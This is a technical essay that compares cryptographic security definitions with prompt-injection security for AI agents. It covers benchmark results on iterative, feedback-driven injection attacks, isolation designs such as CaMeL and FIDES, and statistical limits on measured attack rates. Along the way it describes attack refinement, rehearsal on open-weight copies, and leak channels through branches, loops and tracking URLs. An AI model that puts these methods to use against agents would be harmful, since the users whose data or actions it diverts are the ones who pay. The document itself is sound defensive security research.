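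SSL required the browser to prove that it knew the secret, but only after the server had reacted to the format, so the attacker could stop before that point. Sending the same alert for every failure was not necessarily enough. A server that checks a signature only on correctly formatted messages takes longer to process them, and the delay reveals what a distinct alert would. Another researcher, Hal Finney, checked three SSL servers on Bleichenbacher's behalf. One verified only the format, another made further checks but sent different alerts for different failures, and the third revealed nothing.

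### Authenticated encryption

Authenticated encryption makes the oracle useless. The sender encrypts the message and then uses a second key to compute an authentication tag on the ciphertext. The receiver checks the tag first and, if it is wrong, returns one fixed error without decrypting anything.

If an attacker now submits a ciphertext that it received in reply to an encryption request, it gets back a message it already knew. If it submits any other ciphertext, such as the one with the flipped bit from the earlier attack, it gets the fixed error unless it has forged a tag. By the Difference Lemma, decryption queries can therefore raise its probability of winning by at most the probability of a forgery. With 128-bit tags and 2⁴⁰ attempts (about a trillion), that is around 2⁻⁸⁸, plus whatever weakness the tag function has.

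This works because the sender and the receiver share keys. In public-key encryption, a stranger can also produce valid ciphertexts, so the receiver should instead accept a ciphertext only if whoever made it already knew the message inside. Decrypting it then tells the sender nothing new. Shoup writes that every defence proposed against chosen-ciphertext attacks adds some redundancy to the ciphertext for the receiver to check. Cramer and Shoup (1998) published a practical public-key scheme of this kind and proved it secure in the adaptive game under a standard hardness assumption.

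Bleichenbacher warned that the receiver must time the integrity check carefully because the interval between decryption and the check is critical. He recommended a newer version of the RSA format that includes such a check. Some implementations of that version still revealed whether decryption or the integrity check had failed, and a later attack used this to decrypt messages with far fewer queries than Bleichenbacher's had needed.

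### What an attacker on a language model may query

A game for prompt injection also has to specify which oracles the attacker gets. The challenge ciphertext corresponds roughly to the target context, meaning the developer's rules, the user's request and any other documents the model will read along with the planted text. An attacker who plants text on a shopping page knows the page and can guess the request, while one who emails a stranger's assistant knows much less.

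| What the attacker queries | What comes back | Who can notice | Queries after the attacker knows the target context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface to the same model | Text, refusals, response time, sometimes token probabilities | The company that runs the interface | Yes, by pasting the context in |
| Open-weight copy of the model | Everything, including probabilities and internal values | Nobody | Yes, without limit |
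| The victim's own agent | Visible effects, such as a reply, a tool call or a delay | The victim | Yes, but each query is another attack on the victim |

The victim's agent reveals the least to an attacker, but one bit may be enough. The attacker could include a unique web address in each email and watch whether the agent opens it. Like the SSL alert, this would show whether an attempt had passed a certain stage, and the attacker could use that to improve the next one.

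*PIPETTE* separates two abilities that the word "adaptive" often covers. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes. An iterative-adaptive attacker queries the target repeatedly and revises its text in response. An attacker can have either ability without the other, so a reported success rate means little unless the tester says which of them the attacker had.

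The number of queries also matters. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares jailbreaks, defines the success rate at budget B as the share of requests for which an attack succeeds within B calls to the target.

  

Plotting this for every B gives a curve that plays the same role as the advantage function in concrete security. The curve is only a lower bound, since a better attacker might do more with the same queries.

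### Measured effects of query access

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, pitted language models against each other in 21 scenarios. In one of them, the defending model drafts replies to support tickets, one of which the attacker wrote. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier texts, the defender's replies and whether each attempt had counted as a success, while the defender started every round with no memory. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 battles in total.

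In the first round, attacks succeeded in none of the battles against Opus or GPT-5.4 and in 1.0% of those against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the success rate was still rising at the end of the last round.

Extra attempts could account for some of this. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, not far below Gemini's figure. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios, in which some attackers had 15 attempts but couldn't see their earlier texts or the replies. These attackers succeeded in none of 36 battles, while attackers who could see them succeeded in 13 of 36. No successes in 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but most of the gain in these scenarios still seems to come from the feedback.

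The gain also depends on which attacker uses the feedback. Opus succeeded in 53 of 315 battles as the attacker, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 17 of 315. Jain and colleagues point out that an attacking model may refuse to write some attacks that a human attacker would write.

The effects are much larger when the attacker gets more attempts and more detailed feedback. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites and tested them on seven agents with 1,024 tasks each. Unchanged, the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. The attacker was then allowed up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, one model used the agent's run to work out why the attack had failed, and another rewrote the injection. The success rate rose to 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.8%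 and 95.4% against the other five.

Attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded much more often than attacks that had to change something in the application, such as a file or a message. The success rates were 40.6% and 7.9% against Sonnet 5, and 81.4% and 28.5% against GPT-5.5.

*IterInject* (2026) reports a similar increase on four other models. Its starting texts alone succeeded in 19 of 992 cases, and revising them using feedback raised the total to 635.

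In the experiments of Jain and Chen, the target context stayed the same between attempts, so the attacker had the equivalent of decryption queries after the challenge. The attacker also saw a record of everything the agent did, which few victims would publish. None of the three experiments measures how much token probabilities or response times help the attacker separately from the text itself.

### Where the comparison with ciphers holds and where it fails

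The chosen-ciphertext game and these experiments both show that a system can resist every attacker who sends a single text without seeing how the system reacts, and still fail against one who sees its reactions. A security claim for an agent therefore has to state what the attacker sees, as a claim for a cipher does.

The comparison with chosen-ciphertext attacks fails because an attacker on a language model may not need to query the victim. Only the holder of the key can decrypt, so an attacker on a cipher has to send its decryption queries to the victim, who can count them, limit them or change the key. Anyone can download an open-weight language model, run it without a secret key and test attacks on it for months, and the victim sees nothing until the finished text arrives. The private parts of the context offer some protection, but an attacker can often guess a typical request, and doesn't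 need to know the exact context if the text works in many.

How well a rehearsed attack works on its target depends on which model the attacker rehearsed against. Jain and colleagues took the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged against all three models. The inputs succeeded again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, and in 11.8% against the other two. Between models, the rate differed greatly by direction. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

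The rule that bars the challenge ciphertext has no good equivalent either. Suppose a game let the attacker test texts on the victim's agent in the real context, then barred it from submitting any text that had already worked. The attacker could change a comma and submit that. Barring near-copies would require a test for whether two texts are the same attack, and two injections can rely on the same trick while sharing almost no words. A non-malleable cipher doesn't need such a test, because it turns every altered ciphertext into an error. A language model is malleable by design, because its usefulness depends on responding to a paraphrase much as it does to the original.

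A game for prompt injection can avoid the problem by following the forgery game instead. The attacker wins as soon as any text it sends to the victim's agent succeeds, so the game doesn't have to bar any queries. The game must also let the attacker test texts on a copy of the agent. Successes on the copy don't count as wins, and the attacker's budget should list these tests separately from the texts it sends to the victim.

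### Rate limits and uniform refusals

A developer can try to remove the oracle, as Finney's third SSL server did, by making an agent respond to every blocked text with the same words after the same delay. The control experiment suggests that this would help against an attacker who has nothing else to learn from. But an attacker can usually tell when an attack succeeds, because the payment arrives or the file disappears. A useful assistant also has to respond differently to different emails, whereas a server loses nothing by treating all malformed ciphertexts alike. Uniform refusals from the victim's agent also don't stop an attacker from learning by practising on a copy.

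Limiting the number of queries is the other obvious measure. It would have worked well against Bleichenbacher's attack, which needed hundreds of times more malformed messages than a limit of 1,000 would have allowed. Prompt injection takes far fewer queries. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to resist injection, ran a search attack on 80 *AgentDojo* cases with up to 800 attempts each. The medians below count only the cases in which the attack succeeded.

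| Target | Cases in which the attack succeeded | Median queries | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 81.3% | 13 | $0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with MetaSecAlign | 78.8% | 53 | $2.56 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 8.8% | 96 | $13.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 29 | $1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 29 | $0.91 |

A limit of ten queries would have stopped at least half of the successful attacks in every row. For undefended Qwen, that would still leave a success rate of up to 40%. MetaSecAlign barely lowered the success rate but quadrupled the median number of queries, so a training method that seems to do little against an attacker with 800 attempts may still help when combined with a strict limit. Jailbreak results in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also suggest that a limit does little to protect a weak model. Within ten attempts, its attack succeeded on every goal against an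 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and on 96% of them against a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

A defender can also keep earlier attempts in the agent's context. When Jain and colleagues did this, the attacker's success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5%. It fell to 14.8% when they also adapted the attacker's instructions to a continuing conversation. Like a limit per sender, this defence works only if the agent can link the attempts to one another.

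Authenticated encryption does not depend on any of this. The receiver can answer a trillion altered ciphertexts, and each has the same negligible chance of success, because the attacker learns nothing from the errors. A rate limit on an agent only restricts the number of attempts, and it works best when the attacker has no close copy to practise on. Going by the replay figures, a limit of ten emails should protect a company's assistant much better if it runs on a model that nobody else can query than if it runs on a popular model with a public interface.

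## Unconditional and computational security, compared with isolation and robustness

Most of the cryptographic guarantees described so far depend on a hardness assumption and hold only against attackers with limited computing time. A few schemes have unconditional guarantees, which don't depend on a hardness assumption and hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Isolation is similar for agents, since it limits what injected text can cause, whatever the model does.

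### The one-time pad on a single bit

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob one bit m, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". They have already tossed a fair coin and share the result as a key bit k. Alice sends the ciphertext c = m XOR k. If m is 0, c equals k, and if m is 1, c is the opposite of k. Either way, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so no amount of computing can extract anything about m from c alone.

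Suppose an eavesdropper believes there is an 80% chance that Alice will answer "yes", and then sees c = 1. Either Alice said "yes" and k was 0, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or Alice said "no" and k was 1, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Given c = 1, the probability of "yes" is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, the same as before. Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy requires the probability to stay the same for every message, every ciphertext and every prior belief. For longer messages, Alice and Bob toss a new coin for each bit.

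Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Each key decrypts a given ciphertext to one message, so if there are fewer keys than messages, some message doesn't correspond to any key. An attacker who sees the ciphertext can rule that message out, so the scheme isn't perfectly secret. Since there are 2ⁿ messages of n bits, the scheme needs at least 2ⁿ keys, which means keys of at least n bits. To send a gigabyte, Alice must first get a gigabyte of key to Bob safely.

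"Unconditional" means only that security doesn't depend on a limit to the attacker's computing power. It still depends on Alice and Bob tossing a fair coin, keeping the result secret and using it once.

### An unconditional authentication tag

Perfect secrecy doesn't stop an attacker from changing $100 to $900 in an encrypted message. Mark Wegman and Larry Carter found a way to authenticate messages with an unconditional guarantee and a much shorter key than perfect secrecy requires.

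In the simplest version, the message m is a number smaller than a large prime p. The key consists of two random numbers a and b, also smaller than p, and the tag is

t = a × m + b (modulo p)

An attacker who sees m and t knows that a and b satisfy this equation, but each of the p possible values of a fits it with exactly one b, so every a remains equally likely. To forge a tag t′ for a different message m′, the attacker also needs a × m′ + b = t′. Subtracting the two equations gives a × (m′ − m) = t′ − t, which exactly one value of a satisfies. The forgery therefore succeeds with probability 1/p, however much computing power the attacker has.

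For a longer message, the sender splits it into L blocks, m₁ to m_L, and computes

t = m₁a + m₂a² + … + m_L a^L + b (modulo p)

A forged message with the same number of blocks now has to satisfy a polynomial equation in a, of degree at most L, which has at most L solutions. A single forgery therefore succeeds with probability at most L/p, and q attempts succeed with probability at most qL/p. If p is slightly above 2¹²⁸, a one-megabyte message has about 2¹⁶ blocks, so a single forgery succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻¹¹². The key is only about 256 bits long.

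The sender can keep the same a but needs a fresh b for every message. From two tags with the same b, an attacker could derive an equation in a alone and solve it. Practical systems usually generate the values of b from one short key with a cipher, which makes the guarantee computational again.

### Replacing the model with the attacker's own

A guarantee for an agent is unconditional in this sense if it holds even when the attacker wrote the language model. A learned defence fails this test because it depends on the model's decisions, but a rule in ordinary code still holds. For example, if the program around an assistant refuses to send email to any address the user hasn't typed, the probability of an email to any other address is zero for every attacker and every model.

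Robustness, the protection a learned defence gives, depends on how good the attacker is, as the search attacks on twelve published defences showed. Three recent designs try to provide isolation while still letting agents do useful work.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It divides the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program, the interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

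1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and returns a value in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter attaches a tag, or capability, to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
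5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their tags and allows or denies the call.

In one example, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, asks the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. Someone who plants an instruction in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never sees the channel. But they can make the quarantined model return their own address instead of Bob's. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but the tag on the address does if a policy forbids sending messages to addresses from an untrusted source.

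CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan in advance. For example, a company might let an agent disconnect a computer from the network only after the security team approves. CaMeL would discover a missing approval at the last step, after a long and costly analysis. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states, checks every path through them, and returns any path that breaks a rule so that the planner can repair the plan. It treats every loop as though it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

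Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks on *AgentDojo*, an early figure that its developers have since revised. Tallam and Miller also say that CaMeL roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that an agent whose quarantined model has to process ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

### FIDES

A CaMeL plan can't change in response to tool outputs, except through branches written into it. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the planner more freedom and tracks what it has read. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label says whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces of data gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. If Ann, Bob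 and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if trusted data alone led to it. A message may be sent only if all its recipients are allowed to read its contents.

A simple agent with these policies soon gets stuck, because reading one untrusted email makes everything it does afterwards untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables. If the user asks to send the top three emails to a colleague, the planner receives only a variable name, which it passes to the messaging tool. If the user asks for a summary, a quarantined model writes it into another variable.

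Sometimes the planner needs to know what an email says before it can choose its next step. For example, the user may want a calendar entry if any of the emails asks for a meeting. The quarantined model can answer "yes" or "no", and ordinary code forces the answer to be one of the two. A planted instruction can then influence the plan by only one bit, which a policy may accept. The planner can also open a variable and read everything in it, but from then on the policies block most actions with consequences.

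Costa and colleagues tested this on *AgentDojo* with the model GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
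| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stop the attacks but make the agent less useful, and the variables recover some of that loss. Averaged over the four areas, the basic agent without protection completes 84% of tasks, and FIDES with policies completes 50%. Many of the failures are intended because the tasks require something the policy forbids. For example, a banking task may tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Other failures occur because the model mishandles variables, and using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

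The zeros depend on which data was labelled untrusted. Costa and colleagues gave a type of data that label if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. Someone who deploys FIDES has no such list of attacks and has to decide which data an attacker might control.

### Counting human approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that it is unfair to compare these designs with an unprotected agent, because real agents ask a person before they do anything consequential, and labels can make most of those questions unnecessary. They therefore measured how many tasks an agent finishes without asking anyone. With the model o3-mini on *AgentDojo*, an agent that asks before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, finished 59.1%.

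Prudentia gives the planner the policies so it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES 75.7%, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals.

On *WASP*, the test for browser agents, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. None diverted Prudentia, which asked for no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. Isolation has no drawback on tasks like these, where the user only wants to post a comment or upvote a post and the agent never needs to read the untrusted text.

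When an agent does ask a person for approval, its security again depends on a decision. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people reject malicious actions, but acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Microsoft (2026) now includes FIDES as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents.

### The reference agent

FIDES and CaMeL need someone to specify which data may go where. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* instead derives the rule from the task itself by comparing two agents. Both follow the same plan, written before either reads untrusted text, and both run under the same monitor, an ordinary program that allows or denies each tool call. They differ in that the model in the deployed agent may obey planted instructions, while the model in the reference agent never does. The deployed agent is relatively secure if,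 whenever an attacker can tell two values of the user's data apart by attacking it, the attacker could also do so by sending some input to the reference agent.

This explains the different verdicts on Alice's calendar and her reset code. A genuine meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the calendar too, but no email makes it reveal the code.

An agent can count as relatively secure even when it leaks more than its plan allows. For example, the plan lets a caller guess Alice's PIN and answers "right" or "wrong", but an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. The agent still meets the definition, because an attacker could tell any two PINs apart through the reference agent by guessing one of them. Yet the attacker learned the whole PIN from one message, rather than only whether one guess was right. Uniform relative security, a stricter definition, closes this gap by requiring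 the input to the reference agent to be the same whatever the secret is.

### The fence theorem

The paper's main theorem is about a fence, a simple monitor that takes away certain tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. If the fence covers every tool an injection can call and never gives those tools back, the agent is relatively secure for every plan.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. Whenever the deployed agent tries an injected call, the monitor denies it and the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same in both, so the attacker receives the same messages from each. This also satisfies the uniform definition. The proof assistant Isabelle has verified the proof.

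Suppose an agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret. If the fence removes the agent's tools after it reads the secret, an injection in the email can make it send the secret while it still has them. If the fence removes them between the email and the secret, an injection can still make the agent send whatever it remembered from earlier sessions. Only removing the tools before the model sees the email prevents both leaks. An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back each time. It can have them safely only if it also starts a new session, because an injection in an old email still in the model's context could make the agent use them.

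The theorem has several other conditions:

- An injection makes a single tool call. It can't run a program that changes the values the plan uses later.
- The attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when, but this schedule can't depend on the user's secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- Tool calls return only "allowed" or "denied". This excludes a search engine that the attacker runs, which could choose its reply after seeing the query.
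- The attacker can't see denied calls.
- All tool calls and untrusted reads go through the monitor.
- The run ends, or the model at least doesn't go on obeying injections for ever.

The theorem therefore doesn't quite cover a model that the attacker wrote, since such a model could read the secret and decide when to act on it. The theorem still covers far more than any list of test attacks, because the attacker may choose any wording and any schedule fixed in advance.

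The guarantee also depends on what the attacker sees. The paper defines three levels:

| Attacker | What they see |
|---|---|
| Event-level | The contents and order of the agent's messages |
| Step-level | Also when each message arrives |
| With views | Also denied calls, for example in an error message, or which source the agent reads |

The fence theorem holds at the event level, and a step-level version also requires that the user's secrets don't affect the order of the plan's steps. The levels aren't strictly ordered by strength, because each compares only certain pairs of runs. The event-level definition compares two runs only if they send the attacker equally many messages between reads. An injection could make an agent fetch a permitted page if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden page if it is 1, so that the attacker learns the bit from whether a request arrives. The event-level definition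 doesn't compare these two runs, but the step-level definition does, so the leak violates it.

The paper also analyses small formal models of other defences. A monitor with CaMeL-style tags that blocks every message carrying private data is secure whatever the quarantined model does. But in the paper's example it also blocks the honest reply, and it leaks if the attacker can see the blocked request. The results cover 25 miniature agents, so they don't show how many tasks a real agent would complete. But the fence clearly stops an agent from answering an email if reading the email takes away its ability to send.

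### What isolation has to trust

Isolation depends on more conditions than the one-time pad, which needs a random key and two careful users. CaMeL and FIDES assume that the user's request, the tools and the planner are trustworthy, but the planner is a language model and can misunderstand a request even without an attacker. Tallam and Miller warn that a user might paste in a request written by a scammer, in which case the trusted input is the attack. The interpreter also has to work, and the labels and policies have to be correct. These conditions are easier to check than a model's behaviour, because ordinary code either refuses a call or doesn't, and testers can examine each rule separately. But the system gives no protection where a rule is missing.

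### What isolation leaves open

The one-time pad hides everything about a message except its length. Isolation restricts only particular effects, and an attacker may be content with others. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary. This breaks no policy, since the summary goes to the right person, but the user reads it and concludes that nothing has happened. A policy could also require the summary's contents to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of emails at all. *AgentSecBench* removed the secret before the model read it, which also helps only with data the task doesn't need.

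Information can also escape through the agent's choices. In one of the models in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so the tag check allows either. A planted instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, so the attacker learns one bit about them. CaMeL's strict mode also tags values according to the conditions that led to them, to close this channel. FIDES's formal guarantee does not cover such leaks, or leaks through timing and the size of network messages. Costa and colleagues accept this because a rule against all these leaks would forbid nearly every visible action after the agent reads anything private.

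A loop can reveal more than a branch. Tallam and Miller describe a plan that reads a secret number and contacts a website that many times, so the website's log reveals the number. If the secret lies between 1 and 1,000, one run leaks about ten bits. They suggest capping such loops or combining the requests into one. An error that occurs only for certain secrets also leaks information about the secret.

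### Paying in usefulness instead of key

Perfect secrecy always requires a key at least as long as the message, whereas the burden of isolation depends on the task, and better designs have reduced it, as Prudentia did compared with FIDES. Some of that burden is unavoidable. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the email has to determine the agent's actions, so no rule can allow the task and also prevent the sender from controlling those actions. The user has to vouch for the email or limit which of its requests the agent may carry out.

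Most people who need secrecy accept a computational guarantee instead of using the one-time pad, because a short key is much more convenient. A developer who finds isolation too restrictive has no equivalent option, because no hardness assumption supports a model's robustness. A robust model can still be useful within an isolated system, for example to make corrupted summaries rarer.

### Certified robustness

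One kind of robustness does come with an unconditional bound. Randomised smoothing, a method developed for image classifiers, adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning answer for a share p of noisy copies (with p above one half), then no change to the image smaller than

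σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.

The proof works for any classifier. A small change to an image shifts its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and the two clouds overlap so much that no function can give very different results on them. The noise hides the attacker's change much as the pad hides a message, but only partly. The classifier's owner can only estimate p from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

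With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified size is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A typical colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over these values alters each by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A larger σ certifies larger changes but makes the noisy copies harder to recognise.

Versions of the method for text delete words, since text has no brightness to adjust. Suppose a detector classifies a 200-word email by repeatedly picking 20 words at random, judging each selection, and taking a majority vote. If an attacker replaces five words, about 41% of selections include at least one of them, and the other 59% are unchanged. If 95% of the votes on the original email were for "harmful", at least 54% still are, so the verdict stays the same whatever the new words are. With six replaced words,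 the guaranteed share falls below half and the certificate no longer holds. The detector also has to judge emails correctly from a tenth of their words.

Another version protects a filter for harmful requests against text added at the end. The program removes the last word, then the last two, and so on up to 20, runs the filter on each shortened version, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags the original request, the program also blocks that request followed by any 20 extra words, because one of the shortened versions is the original. Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If the attacker can scatter the 20 words anywhere in a 200-word text, there are more than 10²⁷ ways to remove 20 words, which is too many to check.

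All these certificates compare an altered input with an original and guarantee the same answer for both. They are useful against an attacker who can change a few words of a document that somebody else wrote. The sender of a malicious email writes all of it, so there is no original to compare it with. A certificate that allowed every word to change would guarantee that the assistant gives the same answer whatever the email contains, so the assistant couldn't summarise emails.

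## Estimating very small attack probabilities from a finite number of tests

No certificate covers an email that the attacker writes from scratch, so the developer of a learned defence has to run attacks and count the successes. To claim a smaller attack probability, the developer has to run more attacks.

### When every attack fails

Suppose a tester draws n attacks independently from a large collection, and each succeeds with the same unknown probability p. All n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run like this would be very unlikely if p were large, so the tester finds the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

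(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent tests of an attack produce no successes, the 95% upper limit for its success probability p is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 tests with no successes, the limit is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of runs of 1,000 tests would include at least one success.

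If k attacks succeed, the tester can use the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Its two ends satisfy

P(at most k successes in n tests, if p = upper end) = 0.025

P(at least k successes in n tests, if p = lower end) = 0.025

where exactly i successes have probability C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. If six of *AgentDojo*'s 629 attacks succeeded, the interval would run from about 0.35% to 2.1%.

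The company that expected 1,000 malicious emails needed an attack success rate of at most 2⁻³⁰ per email. Showing this by testing would take 3.2 billion clean tests, which would cost $32 million at one cent each. A limit of 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about 3.3 × 10¹² clean tests and cost $33 billion. A limit of 2⁻¹²⁸ would take about 10³⁹ clean tests, or about 30 trillion years on a billion computers that each run a billion tests a second. Cryptographers conjecture such limits for AES rather than establishing them by testing.

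### Published rates and their sample sizes

Anthropic publishes prompt-injection success rates in the system cards that accompany its models. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports an attack success rate against Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts on a broader benchmark. According to TechFeed, that benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

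Public contests are much larger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

The table applies the formulas to these figures as though every test were independent. The calculation also relies on each of the 1,130 attacks having run once, so that 0.2% means two successes.

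| Test | Successes | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0 of 200 | 0 to 1.5% |
| Opus 5, browser | 0 of 129 | 0 to 2.3% |
| Opus 5, broader benchmark, one attempt | 2 of 1,130 | 0.02% to 0.6% |
| 2026 contest, all models | 8,648 of 271,588 | 3.12% to 3.25% |

The perfect browser score is therefore compatible with a rate of 2.3%, at which about 23 of the company's 1,000 emails would succeed. On the broader benchmark, the older Opus 4.8 had a single-attempt rate of 0.5%, or six successes, with limits of 0.2% and 1.2%. These limits overlap with those for Opus 5, so the single-attempt results barely distinguish the two models. The 15-attempt results do show a large gap between Opus 5 and its competitors, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% and Muse Spark at 16.5%.

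Sampling error in the contest is very small, and the choice of denominator affects the success rate far more. Contestants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The success rate was 12.8% across the 67,634 submitted attacks but 3.2% across all attempts.

### The average attack and the best attack

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 attacks, of which 999 never work and one always does. A tester who draws 100 of them at random with replacement sees no success about 90% of the time and reports an upper limit of 3%. That limit is correct for the average success rate, which is 0.1%, but an attacker who uses the one attack that works succeeds every time.

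A cipher's security definition bounds each attacker's advantage, whereas the upper limit from a test applies only to the average attack. The lower limit is more useful because it also applies to the best attack, which must succeed at least as often as the average one.

The difference can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the 2026 contest, 0.5%. In a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran the contest, a single "very strong" attack against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which some 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. When the organisers reused a selection of those attacks, the success rate came close to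 100% within ten queries for most models, including some that had not been in the contest.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injection, because contestants saw the whole conversation before writing their attacks, and real attackers rarely do. But the rates average over everyone who took part, and a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Successes also kept rising in proportion to attempts until the end, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

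A test in which every attack fails can also be a poor guide to later tests. All 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed, which gave an upper limit of 1.5% on the attack success rate. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Either the newer model was weaker or the attacks were stronger, and the earlier limit accounted for neither possibility.

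### Repeated variants, judges and stopping rules

The formulas also assume that the tests are independent. Suppose a tester's 1,000 attacks are 50 rewordings of each of 20 ideas. If the rewordings of an idea always succeed or fail together, the tester has in effect run 20 tests, and the upper limit when no attack succeeds is 14% instead of 0.3%. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicate attacks by comparing hashes, which catches only exact copies because even an extra full stop changes the hash.

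Repeated attempts at the same scenario have a similar problem. In a graphical interface, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat reports that the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would almost certainly include a success, so some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt. The two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test may have had only 14 scenarios. In that case the confidence limits would be 49% to 95% without safeguards and 29% to 82% with them, however many attempts were made at each scenario.

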